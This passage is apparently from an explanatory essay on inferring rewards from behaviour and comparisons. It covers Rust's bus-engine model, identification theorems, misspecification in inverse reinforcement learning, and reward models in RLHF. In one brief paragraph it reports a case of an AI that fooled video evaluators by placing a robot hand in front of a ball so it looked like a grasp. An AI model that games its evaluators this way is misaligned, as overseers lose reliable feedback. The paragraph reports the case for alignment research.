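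Knowledge about buses gives stronger evidence. The myopic model with a straight-line cost can explain the replacements only if running costs rise by about $70 a month for every 5,000 miles. At 300,000 miles, a bus would then cost about $4,200 a month more to run than one with a new engine, compared with about $100 in the far-sighted model. Rust considered such a steep rise implausible. Zurcher also said that maintenance costs rose very slowly with mileage. When asked which curves of replacement probabilities best described his behaviour, he chose those from the far-sighted model with straight-line and square-root costs.

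Even then, Rust could not estimate the discount factor precisely. Lowering it from 0.9999 to 0.98 barely changed the fit, because a lower discount factor and a higher replacement cost both delay replacement.

### What the choices identify

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much an observer has to assume. Suppose we fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random terms, and the present and future utility of one reference action. Then exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits any given set of choice probabilities. If we change any of the things we fixed, other utilities fit the same data equally well. The theorem on entropy-regularised agents is the machine-learning counterpart.

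For the buses, replacement can serve as the reference action. If we assume a discount factor and the rewards for replacement, the choice probabilities determine the future values. We then get the running costs by subtracting the discounted difference in future values from the log odds of keeping an engine. When the discount factor is zero, there is nothing to subtract, but some set of running costs still fits the choices, so the last row of the table is a tie. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the point that a static model can reproduce the choices of any dynamic one.

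Even without the reference utilities, the data determine how much better it is to keep the engine now and replace it next month than to replace it in both months, if the manager behaves optimally afterwards. This calculation requires the discount factor and the distribution of the random terms.

### Finding the discount factor

To learn the discount factor, an observer can look for something that affects the future but not the present. Suppose two buses have the same mileage and the same costs this month, but an inspection shows that a part in one engine will become expensive to maintain from next month. A myopic manager would treat the two buses alike, whereas a far-sighted one would be more likely to replace the faulty engine now.

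We can calculate the discount factor γ from the size of the difference. Suppose the manager replaces the sound engine with probability 2% each month, and would replace the faulty one with probability 10% next month if he kept it until then. In Rust's model, the fault divides this month's odds of keeping the engine by (10/2)^γ. The chance of replacing the faulty engine this month is therefore 2% if γ = 0, 4.4% if γ = 0.5, and 9.3% if γ = 0.9999.

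Economists have often relied on this kind of reasoning. For example, a study of textbook demand assumed that a book's expected resale price affects a student's decision to buy only through future payoffs. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that such a variable gives one equation for the discount factor γ, which may have several solutions. The number of solutions is finite if we exclude values of γ close to 1.

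Two discount factors can fit the same choices. Suppose an action has the same immediate reward in two states, but leads to an opportunity after one period in the first state and to the same opportunity after two periods in the second. If the opportunity is worth 1, as measured by the agent's choices when it arises, the log odds of the action differ between the two states by γ − γ². A difference of 0.16 fits both γ = 0.2, where the agent gives little weight to the opportunity in either state, and γ = 0.8, where the extra period of delay matters little to the agent.

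This can't happen with the engines, because a replacement erases the engine's history. The value of replacing is the same for every engine, which makes the equation linear in γ. Abbring and Daljord prove that problems of this kind, and problems where the agent chooses when to stop, have a unique solution.

A model with such a variable, unlike the unrestricted model, cannot fit every set of choice probabilities. If the manager replaced the faulty engine less often than the sound one this month, no discount factor between 0 and 1 would explain the choices. The observer still has to know that the variable has no effect on present utility. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) covers agents who give extra weight to the present, which leaves two discount factors unknown. Identifying both requires at least two restrictions of this kind.

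### Two explanations of the same choices

Even an observer who knows the discount factor has to choose the reference utilities. In a simpler fleet, engines are either young or old, the manager decides once a year, and γ = 0.9. A young or newly installed engine has a 50% chance of being old the next year. An old engine stays old until the manager replaces it. He replaces 2% of young engines and 20% of old ones each year.

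Here are two sets of rewards that produce exactly these choices:

| Action | Replacement costs the same at any age | Running costs the same at any age |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a young engine | 0 | 0 |
| Keep an old engine | −1.47 | 0 |
| Replace a young engine | −3.89 | −3.89 |
| Replace an old engine | −3.89 | −1.22 |

The first set follows Rust's assumption and implies that old engines are expensive to run. Under the second, old engines cost no more to run than young ones but are cheaper to replace, as if a dealer paid 2.67 more for them in part exchange. The two sets differ only by an end-point term.

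The table below shows how often each set predicts that the manager will replace an old engine after a permanent change:

| Change | Replacement costs the same at any age | Running costs the same at any age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| A subsidy of 1 for each replacement | 37% | 37% |
| Every engine becomes old within a year | 8% | 23% |
| Running an old engine costs 50% more | 42% | 20% |

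The two sets give the same result for the subsidy for the same reason that the two-state agent's rewards gave the same result for a toll. They would also give the same result for any other tax or payment whose amount is known in the units of the reward.

When engines wear faster, the old end-point term no longer cancels. If every engine is old by the following year, the future is the same whatever the manager does, so only the immediate rewards matter. These differ by 2.42 in the first set and by 1.22 in the second.

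The size of a proportional change in running costs also depends on the normalisation, even though the engines wear at the same rate as before. A 50% increase is substantial if the normalisation puts the running cost at 1.47, but adds nothing if it puts the cost at zero. An observer who knows the amount of the increase, rather than the percentage, can treat it like the subsidy.

Abbring and Daljord cite theorems by Norets and Tang and by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that predictions generally depend on the reference utility. But Rawat and Rust describe later work by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues identifying important classes of predictions that are the same under every normalisation. An economist can therefore check whether a prediction depends on the arbitrary choice of reference utility before relying on it.

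Predictions that don't depend on the normalisation may still depend on the discount factor. A permanent subsidy of 1 raises the replacement rate for old engines to 40% if the fleet manager is myopic, but to 37% if the manager is far-sighted. The far-sighted manager responds less because the subsidy will still be there next year. If the subsidy is unexpected and lasts only one year, both managers replace 40% of old engines. That figure assumes Gumbel random terms. With normally distributed terms of the same variance, the prediction from the same original choices would be 39% for old engines, and 6.7% rather than 5.3% for young ones.

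Rust found a similar difference when he used the models to predict Zurcher's demand for engines. The far-sighted and myopic models gave the same prediction at the price Zurcher paid, but the myopic model predicted more replacements at low prices and fewer at high ones. Engine prices had hardly varied, so Rust could not tell from the records which demand curve was right.

### Beliefs as well as preferences

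These calculations also assume that the manager knows how engines wear. Suppose instead that he wrongly believes every engine becomes old within a year, when only half do. If replacement costs the same at any age, his choices imply that running an old engine costs 2.51, not 1.47. Correcting his mistake would raise the replacement rate for old engines from 20% to 52%. An observer who assumed his beliefs were accurate would expect no change.

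The assumption was fairly reasonable for Zurcher, since he had over 20 years' experience and mileage is easy to observe. But his choices don't establish that it was true. With 90 mileage bands and two actions, they supply only 90 probabilities, too few to determine the 16,200 entries in a full table of beliefs about next month's mileage.

Rawat and Rust point out that an observer who knows the reward can infer the beliefs instead. They cite a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the servers' choices of direction then reveal how they think each direction affects their chances. Anderson and colleagues attributed the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. If the reward were unknown, the same serves might instead suggest that the players liked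 serving in certain directions. Errors in how people decide are another unknown.

Rawat and Rust also note that newer methods, which learn from recorded transitions without estimating transition probabilities, have the same problem because they still assume that the people in the data had accurate beliefs.

Missing information about a person's options can also distort the inferred reward. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review models of how people choose routes and daily activities, and warn that a flexible reward can absorb the effects of congestion, recording errors and unavailable alternatives. For example, if a road was closed but the observer thought it was open, drivers will appear to dislike it. Tran and colleagues find that these models have so far had little testing against real interventions or on new road networks.

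Some economic models have passed such tests. Rawat and Rust cite two, one by Todd and Wolpin and one by Lee and colleagues. Each was fitted to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Lee and colleagues studied readers of serialised fiction, who can stop at any time. They set the reward for stopping to zero, both immediately and afterwards, and used this as the reference utility to separate a reader's enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones.

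## Demonstrators whose way of deciding is unknown

To infer Zurcher's costs, Rust had to assume that Zurcher had accurate beliefs and made the best choice given his circumstances, some of which were not recorded. The other methods for inferring rewards also assume a planner, which is a map from reward functions to behaviour, and use it to work back from behaviour to the reward. But people forget things, misjudge risks and put off unpleasant tasks, so nobody knows exactly which planner describes them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked what an observer can infer when both the planner and the reward are unknown.

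### Three explanations that always fit

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π, every reward function satisfies this condition if p is the planner that returns π whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly.

Mindermann and Armstrong describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

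- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward, R_π, is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.
- An indifferent planner returns π and ignores the reward, which is zero everywhere.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −R_π.

The two-state agent always moves from A and stays at B. The reward R_π is 1 for these two actions and 0 for the other two, so the greedy planner chooses them. The reward −R_π is −1 for these actions and 0 for the others, so the anti-greedy planner also chooses them. The indifferent planner is built to take these two actions whatever the reward.

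How well the agent is doing depends on which pair is correct. Its regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of its own policy, under the same reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent earns the maximum of 10 under the first pair, so its regret is 0. Under the second pair there is nothing to gain, so its regret is also 0. Under the third it earns −10 when it could have earned 0, so its regret is 10. A machine that accepted the third explanation would try to help by making the agent stay at A and leave B. If R_π is the true reward, this would reduce the agent's total from 10 to 0.

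The machine cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Let D be the largest regret any policy has under any reward, and suppose it is the gap under R between the best policy and some bad policy. Any policy's loss under R is its distance below the best policy, and its loss under −R is at least its distance above the bad policy. These two distances add to D, so at least one of the losses is D/2 or more. For the two-state agent with rewards between −1 and 1, D is 20, so no policy can guarantee a loss below 10. Mindermann and Armstrong take this bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

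Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help when the planner is unknown. A second environment or discount factor narrowed the set of rewards only because the observer knew the planner. An indifferent planner can produce the agent's policy in every environment whatever the reward is, so the extra observations do not rule out any reward.

In mechanics, a single equation of motion always has a Lagrangian, but most Lagrangians do not fit it, because the action must be stationary. If that rule could also vary, every Lagrangian would fit every motion. R_π resembles Ushveridze's Lagrangian H(dT/dt − 1), which only restated the equations of motion. The sign ambiguity of mechanics also returns when the planner is unknown, because whenever (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p maps each reward function to the policy that p assigns to its negative.

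### Does simplicity help?

These explanations look contrived, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to exclude them. Mindermann and Armstrong's main argument is that it does not. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has three steps:

1. Applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward gives the policy. This takes one short instruction, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
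2. A few more short instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For example, "return this policy for any reward" defines the indifferent planner.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

If the simplest pair took a million bits and the extra instructions took 200, a degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,200 bits. Negation is also a short instruction, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

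The argument assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. In a peculiar enough language, the person's true planner and reward could have the code "0" and all other pairs could have enormous codes. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict the result to languages in which the operations add at most c bits, for some small c. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an open problem. Measuring running time as well as length would not exclude the indifferent planner, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

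The argument so far shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex. Such a pair has to specify how far each decision falls short of the best one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to account for such details. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions, so a reasonable pair also contains information about whoever is judging. The long search for a simple theory of human rationality has not succeeded.

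This part of the argument is weaker because it only gives reasons to think that a reasonable pair is complex, while the conjecture requires the pair to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. Human behaviour is also complex, and its shortest program might use goals and biases, much as a short program for the positions of the planets would use the law of gravity. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program plus some extra instructions, and a strict preference for simplicity would favour the reasonable pair.

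Even then, the negated pair would be only a few bits longer, and a difference that small can depend on the language used to describe the pairs. Economists usually write rewards to maximise, for example, while control engineers write costs to minimise. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a difference of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, but a change of convention could reverse those odds. An observer who only wants to predict the person's behaviour can use either pair, but a machine that maximises the inferred reward needs the correct one.

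### Assumptions that could exclude them

More data cannot help to choose between pairs that predict the same behaviour. If an observer starts out thinking that (p, R) is 99 times as likely as (−p, −R), they will still think so after a million observations. These odds depend on what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, which concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, and Mindermann and Armstrong compare this to David Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. But they do not consider the problem hopeless, because people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, and so must already share many of these assumptions.

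Excluding only the three degenerate pairs would not be enough, because an observer can combine them. For instance, the two-state agent might be greedy at A, with a reward of 1 for moving, and act purely from habit at B. A realistic prior would have to assign probabilities to the planners that human minds might have. Such a prior could exclude the degenerate pairs, but choosing it would require normative assumptions.

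Facts about particular biases can supply part of the planner. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses a simulated road called *DrivingWorld* to study drivers who overlook things. The penalty is 1 for a straight move, 2 for a diagonal move and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Ice has no penalty of its own, but a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4, so crossing ice between two cones adds an average penalty of 4. An attentive driver should avoid the ice if this only means replacing two straight moves with two diagonal ones, which adds a penalty of 2.

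A driver who goes straight ahead may not have noticed the ice. An observer who assumes full attention must instead conclude that driving on ice between cones is worth at least 2 to the driver, and the inverse reinforcement learning model fitted in the paper includes a reward term for this. A warning sign could distinguish the two explanations if we assume that signs change what drivers notice but not what they like.

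*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) similarly assumes that the reward stays the same across all demonstrations. The demonstrator gives some initial demonstrations, then receives a request for more that specifies which features of the task to attend to. The model treats the new demonstrations as reliable evidence about those features and weak evidence about the others.

A known kind of bias can even make a reward easier to infer. In the two-state example, the short-sighted agent's choices revealed its immediate rewards, whereas a far-sighted agent's choices also depend on future value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites work by Chan and colleagues showing that modelling structured irrationality can improve inference over assuming perfect rationality.

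Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks with known rewards. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credits Shah and colleagues with pioneering work on learning planners from data. For example, if people pick more apples when paid for apples and more pears when paid for pears, they are neither ignoring the payment nor trying to minimise it. The tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe similarly used a known reward to infer beliefs. But the observer still has to assume that people plan the same way when the reward is unknown, and someone who makes good decisions about small payments in an experiment may make poor ones about a pension.

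*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning what earns a reward and gradually gets better at choosing. Assuming steady improvement helps determine the sign of the reward, because a demonstrator who gets better under R gets worse under −R. The assumption does not exclude the zero reward, under which every choice is optimal from the start.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

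Skalse argues that psychology and machine learning can make models of human planning more accurate, but never completely accurate. We therefore need to know how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors about the planner are harmless. If the observer assumes a planner f but the person follows g, then with unlimited data the observer infers a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. By a strict standard, the error is harmless if R_h always ranks all policies in the same order as R*. By a weaker standard, the two rewards only need to have the same optimal policies.

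The table compares three common planners. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Unlike the entropy-regularised agent, it does not count randomness in its future actions as a benefit.

| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the order of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
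|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | wrong level of randomness | any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Entropy-regularised | wrong level of randomness | wrong level of randomness, and others with no simple description |

Assuming the wrong level of randomness is harmless by these standards because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also explains this. The scale still matters for predicting how an agent responds to money, such as how the two-state agent responds to a toll.

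Errors in the discount factor or the transition dynamics fail both standards for all three planners. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that nearly correct values do not guarantee a similar reward, although they had expected such values to lead to one.

The distance between two rewards is measured after removing any differences due to end-point terms or to shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes, and rescaling the rewards to the same size. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites. If actions have some effect on what happens next, any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rescaled rewards.

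The two-state agent shows how a small error can have such a large effect. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9, λ is 1, and it chooses to go to B 80% of the time from either state. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 can explain this with any function v, using the reward

log π(a|s) + v(s) − 0.89v(s′) = log π(a|s) + [v(s) − 0.9v(s′)] + 0.01v(s′).

At the true discount factor, the term in square brackets contributes only an end-point term, which doesn't change the best behaviour, but the last term can change it. If v(A) = 0 and v(B) = −1,000, the last term is a penalty of 10 each time the agent goes to B. The rest of the reward favours B by only 1.39, so a machine that maximises this reward with the correct discount factor will go to A and stay there.

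The error is large only because it multiplies a large value. If the observer knows that every reward lies between −10 and 10, v(A) and v(B) can differ by only about 10, so the error can change the comparison by only about 0.1, which is too small to matter for this agent. But an agent that goes to B 51% of the time favours it by only 0.04, and the error could still reverse that preference.

As an example of an error in the dynamics, suppose we assume that the courier meets heavy traffic on half of the drives to the warehouse. Adding 1,000 to the reward when there is traffic and subtracting 1,000 when there is none would then leave the expected reward unchanged. But if the true frequency is 49%, this change lowers the expected reward by 20, far more than the difference of 2 between the courier's two routes.

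Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. An agent that goes to B 50.1% of the time and one that goes there 49.9% of the time may have exactly opposite rewards, and 10,000 observed choices would not reliably tell them apart. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner whose behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that none of the three standard planners is robust to such small changes. If the agent is nearly indifferent, a mistake may do it little harm, but nearly even choices can also come from an agent that chooses very erratically between outcomes that matter a lot to it.

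These are worst-case results, and knowledge about the reward can rule out the worst cases. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong value does no harm. Skalse and Abate suggest looking for such restrictions, but warn that the restricted class must contain the true reward. The discount factor is a practical concern because published estimates for people vary widely, and Rust could not estimate Zurcher's precisely.

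### Limiting mistakes instead of modelling them

An observer can avoid specifying a planner by assuming only a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep only the rewards under which each demonstrator k's policy falls short of the best policy by at most εₖ. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set of rewards, provided the limits are correct.

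No demonstrator needs to be nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators' different strengths rule out enough wrong rewards, the truly optimal policy can be optimal, or nearly so, under every remaining reward.

They tested this on 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals that acted as shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from everyone else's. The comparison method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, treated all the demonstrators as equally noisy maximisers. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps, with zero being ideal.

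| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Limits on mistakes | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Limits on mistakes | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy barely improved in the second test because it tends to give high rewards to common actions. Most demonstrators walked past any given portal, so this mistake looked desirable.

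Another experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. Kim and colleagues measured how often the learned model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one. With limits on mistakes, this rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward.

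A constant reward satisfies any limit on mistakes, because it makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy known to be much worse, such as a language model before fine-tuning. Both the limits and the baseline are normative assumptions. A random baseline, for example, might do better than a demonstrator who acted against their own reward. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data.

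### What the person thought was happening

People's beliefs can distort their feedback as well as their actions. In one early experiment, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed the AI had done.

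In their model, an evaluator's score for a video is a sum over features of the AI's behaviour. Each feature contributes how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. Suppose the misleading video gets a score of 5, and we know the evaluator believed it showed a grasp and nothing else of value. Then a grasp is worth 5 to the evaluator. If we ignored the evaluator's belief, we would assign the 5 to holding the hand in front of the ball and train the AI to do that.

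Some ambiguity can remain even if we know all the evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator assumes that every grasped ball is also lifted, we can infer only the combined value of grasping and lifting from the scores. The score for a video that the evaluator correctly sees as a grasp without a lift would let us separate the two values. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if linear combinations of the believed features can reproduce every combination of features possible in the environment.

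An exact model of someone's beliefs is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré also allow a substitute. It must represent every combination of values and resulting feedback that the true model allows. A more flexible substitute is more likely to meet this condition, but it also needs feedback on a wider variety of behaviour to remove the ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper includes no experiments.

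## What people's comparisons add to demonstrations

A demonstration shows which path someone chose, but not how they would rank the paths they rejected. This is why the optimal courier's behaviour could not show whether the direct route earned 6 or 7.9, and why the spring's motion could not show which of two other paths had the lower action. In a comparison, the observer can ask about such paths directly, by showing someone two trajectories and asking which is better, even if the person would never choose either.

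People do not always answer consistently, so the usual model treats their answers as partly random. In suitable units of reward, someone prefers a trajectory with return G₁ to one with return G₂ with probability σ(G₁ − G₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The warehouse route has a return of 8. People prefer it 88% of the time if the direct route has a return of 6, but only 52% of the time if the direct route has a return of 7.9.

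### Whole routes and single steps

Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited comparisons determine about a reward. The answer depends on whether people compare whole trajectories or fragments, and on whether they sometimes make mistakes. A fragment is any stretch of a trajectory, including a single step or an empty stretch.

| Comparisons | What they determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments, noisy | the reward of every possible transition | people prefer doing nothing to driving to the warehouse 73% of the time, so the drive earns −1 |
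| Whole trajectories, noisy | the reward, up to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state | the warehouse route is worth 2 more than the direct route |
| Fragments, noiseless | at best, everything but the scale; at worst, only the order of the rewards and which ones are zero | the drive to the warehouse is worse than nothing, but the direct route could earn 6 or 7.9 |
| Whole trajectories, noiseless | at best, the same as noisy ones, except for the scale | the warehouse route is better than the direct route |

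The potential shaping in the courier's example lowers both routes' returns equally, so comparisons of the two routes cannot detect it. But if some of the courier's days begin at the warehouse, people can compare a day worth 10 with a day worth 8, and they prefer the first 88% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the same two days are worth 5 and 6, and they would prefer the first only 27% of the time. Comparisons across starting states can therefore show where the courier would be better off starting, which demonstrations cannot.

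An observer can learn more from noisy answers than from noiseless ones because people make more mistakes when two returns are close, so the frequency of mistakes measures the gap between the returns. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing every pair compared many times. If the observer does not know the units in which the noise formula holds, the scale of the reward remains undetermined here too.

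Noiseless comparisons may not even determine the best policy. Suppose the courier can choose between a delivery that earns 6 for certain and one that earns 10 or 0 with equal probability. The certain delivery is better, because the gamble averages 5. But someone who always ranks the higher-earning outcome first would give the same answers if the certain delivery earned 4, and then the gamble would be better. Asking people to compare gambles solves this problem, leaving only the scale and the same kind of shaping undetermined.

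Comparisons also separate outcomes that a demonstration averages together. The courier's choices depend only on the average reward of slow and clear drives, but comparing a slow drive with a clear one would reveal any difference in their rewards. This matters when the reward is transferred to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, a policy does not constrain the expected reward of any action whose transition probabilities change in the new environment. Noisy comparisons of fragments remove this ambiguity for every outcome that was already possible in the old environment.

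### A free constant for every prompt

AI developers mostly collect comparisons to train language models. An annotator reads a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, and chooses the better answer. The developer then fits a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

A 73% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 1. The formula contains only reward differences, so adding any c(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt x leaves the probabilities unchanged. A prompt is like a starting state, and because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

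Unlike a single equation of motion, a set of comparisons may not fit any objective of the assumed form. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if people prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time, the reward gap in each pair is about 1. The gap between a and c is then about 2, so people must prefer a to c about 88% of the time. If they don't, no Bradley-Terry reward fits their choices.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers, a, b, c and d, in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. No reward can produce this cycle, but a fitting procedure will still return a reward. On average, the log odds favour a and b over c and d, but the best-fitting reward is higher on average for c and d.

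A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still be wrong about the sizes of the gaps. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that the error rate on pairs stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the reward. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 1 and 10, but the model scores them 0, 9 and 10. It ranks every pair correctly, yet it gives a higher score to always choosing the middle answer (9) than to choosing the best and worst equally often (5 on average). The true values are 1 and 5, so the second strategy is worth five times as much. The paper proves that a low error rate alone does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward.

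### The reward implied by a trained policy

Once developers have a reward model, they usually train the language model to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the model before this training and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which keeps the new model close to the old one. The argument for the entropy-regularised agent carries over, with the reference probabilities as weights. For each prompt, the best policy is

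π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

This is the log-policy formula again, with a reference model and no next state. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which substitutes the formula into the Bradley-Terry model to avoid training a separate reward model. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers and cancels, so the developer can fit π directly to the comparisons. The implied reward is therefore β log(π/π_ref) plus an arbitrary function of the prompt.

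Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the same formula applies to any two language models under mild conditions, so we can treat either one as the result of training the other on some reward. The existence of such a reward is not evidence that the model is maximising anything, just as the existence of a Lagrangian for a single equation of motion is not evidence that the physical system is.

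### When the constant matters

The constant c(x) is harmless when a developer trains a model to choose among answers to the same prompt. Adding it to the reward multiplies every exp(r/β) by the same factor, which cancels because Z(x) is multiplied by it too. The constant is also harmless when selecting the highest-scoring of several answers to one prompt, because it shifts all their scores equally.

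Comparing scores across prompts is not safe. If a developer sends every answer with a score below 0 for human review, the arbitrary constants determine which prompts get reviewed.

The constant can also matter when rewards are combined. Adding two rewards only adds their constants, which doesn't affect how answers rank, but taking the lower of two scores can change the ranking. Suppose answer A scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, while answer B scores 3 and 0. The lower scores are 1 and 0, so A ranks higher. Adding 3 to both safety scores doesn't change how the answers compare on safety, but the lower scores become 1 and 3, so B ranks higher.

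Longer conversations add another problem, because the second prompt includes the model's first answer, which can therefore affect which prompt comes next. If one possible second prompt has a constant of 5 and another has 0, training on the total score favours first answers that lead to the prompt with the 5. Potential shaping would cancel this advantage by subtracting the discounted 5 from the reward for the first answer, but constants chosen separately for each prompt don't include this correction.

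### Reward models that fit the same comparisons

Reward models trained on the same limited data can differ by more than a constant. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 comparisons, then froze it and trained ten separate output layers on the same data. They tested the resulting ten models on four sets of prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. In every set, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer was above 3.8, a standard deviation of nearly 2. The gaps between preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially, so the models differed by more than constants. They might still have ranked answers the same way, because differences in scale would also make the gaps vary. The ten models shared almost all their parameters, and fully separate models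 might disagree more.

Banerjee and colleagues also simulated how such errors affect training, with three possible answers and a noisy reward estimate for each. Policies trained on the estimates alone did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time. When training allowed for how uncertain each estimate was, they did worse less than 1% of the time.

Christian and colleagues studied a more systematic cause of disagreement between reward models: the language model each one is trained from. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings. They then had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships.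 In an earlier study of two reward models that another developer had trained on the same data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

When Christian and colleagues trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. When they varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that was still not enough to close the gap between either of them and models based on Qwen. Another group's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though the group's training method was designed to preserve features of the base model.

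One-word answers of this kind are presumably rare in the training data, so the choice among the rewards that fit the data depends on the base model. The narrowing gap suggests that part of the ambiguity comes from having too few relevant comparisons, and a developer could collect more. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect in which reward models give slightly higher scores to answers written by their own base model, whatever data they were trained on.

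### Rewards inferred from a language model's answers

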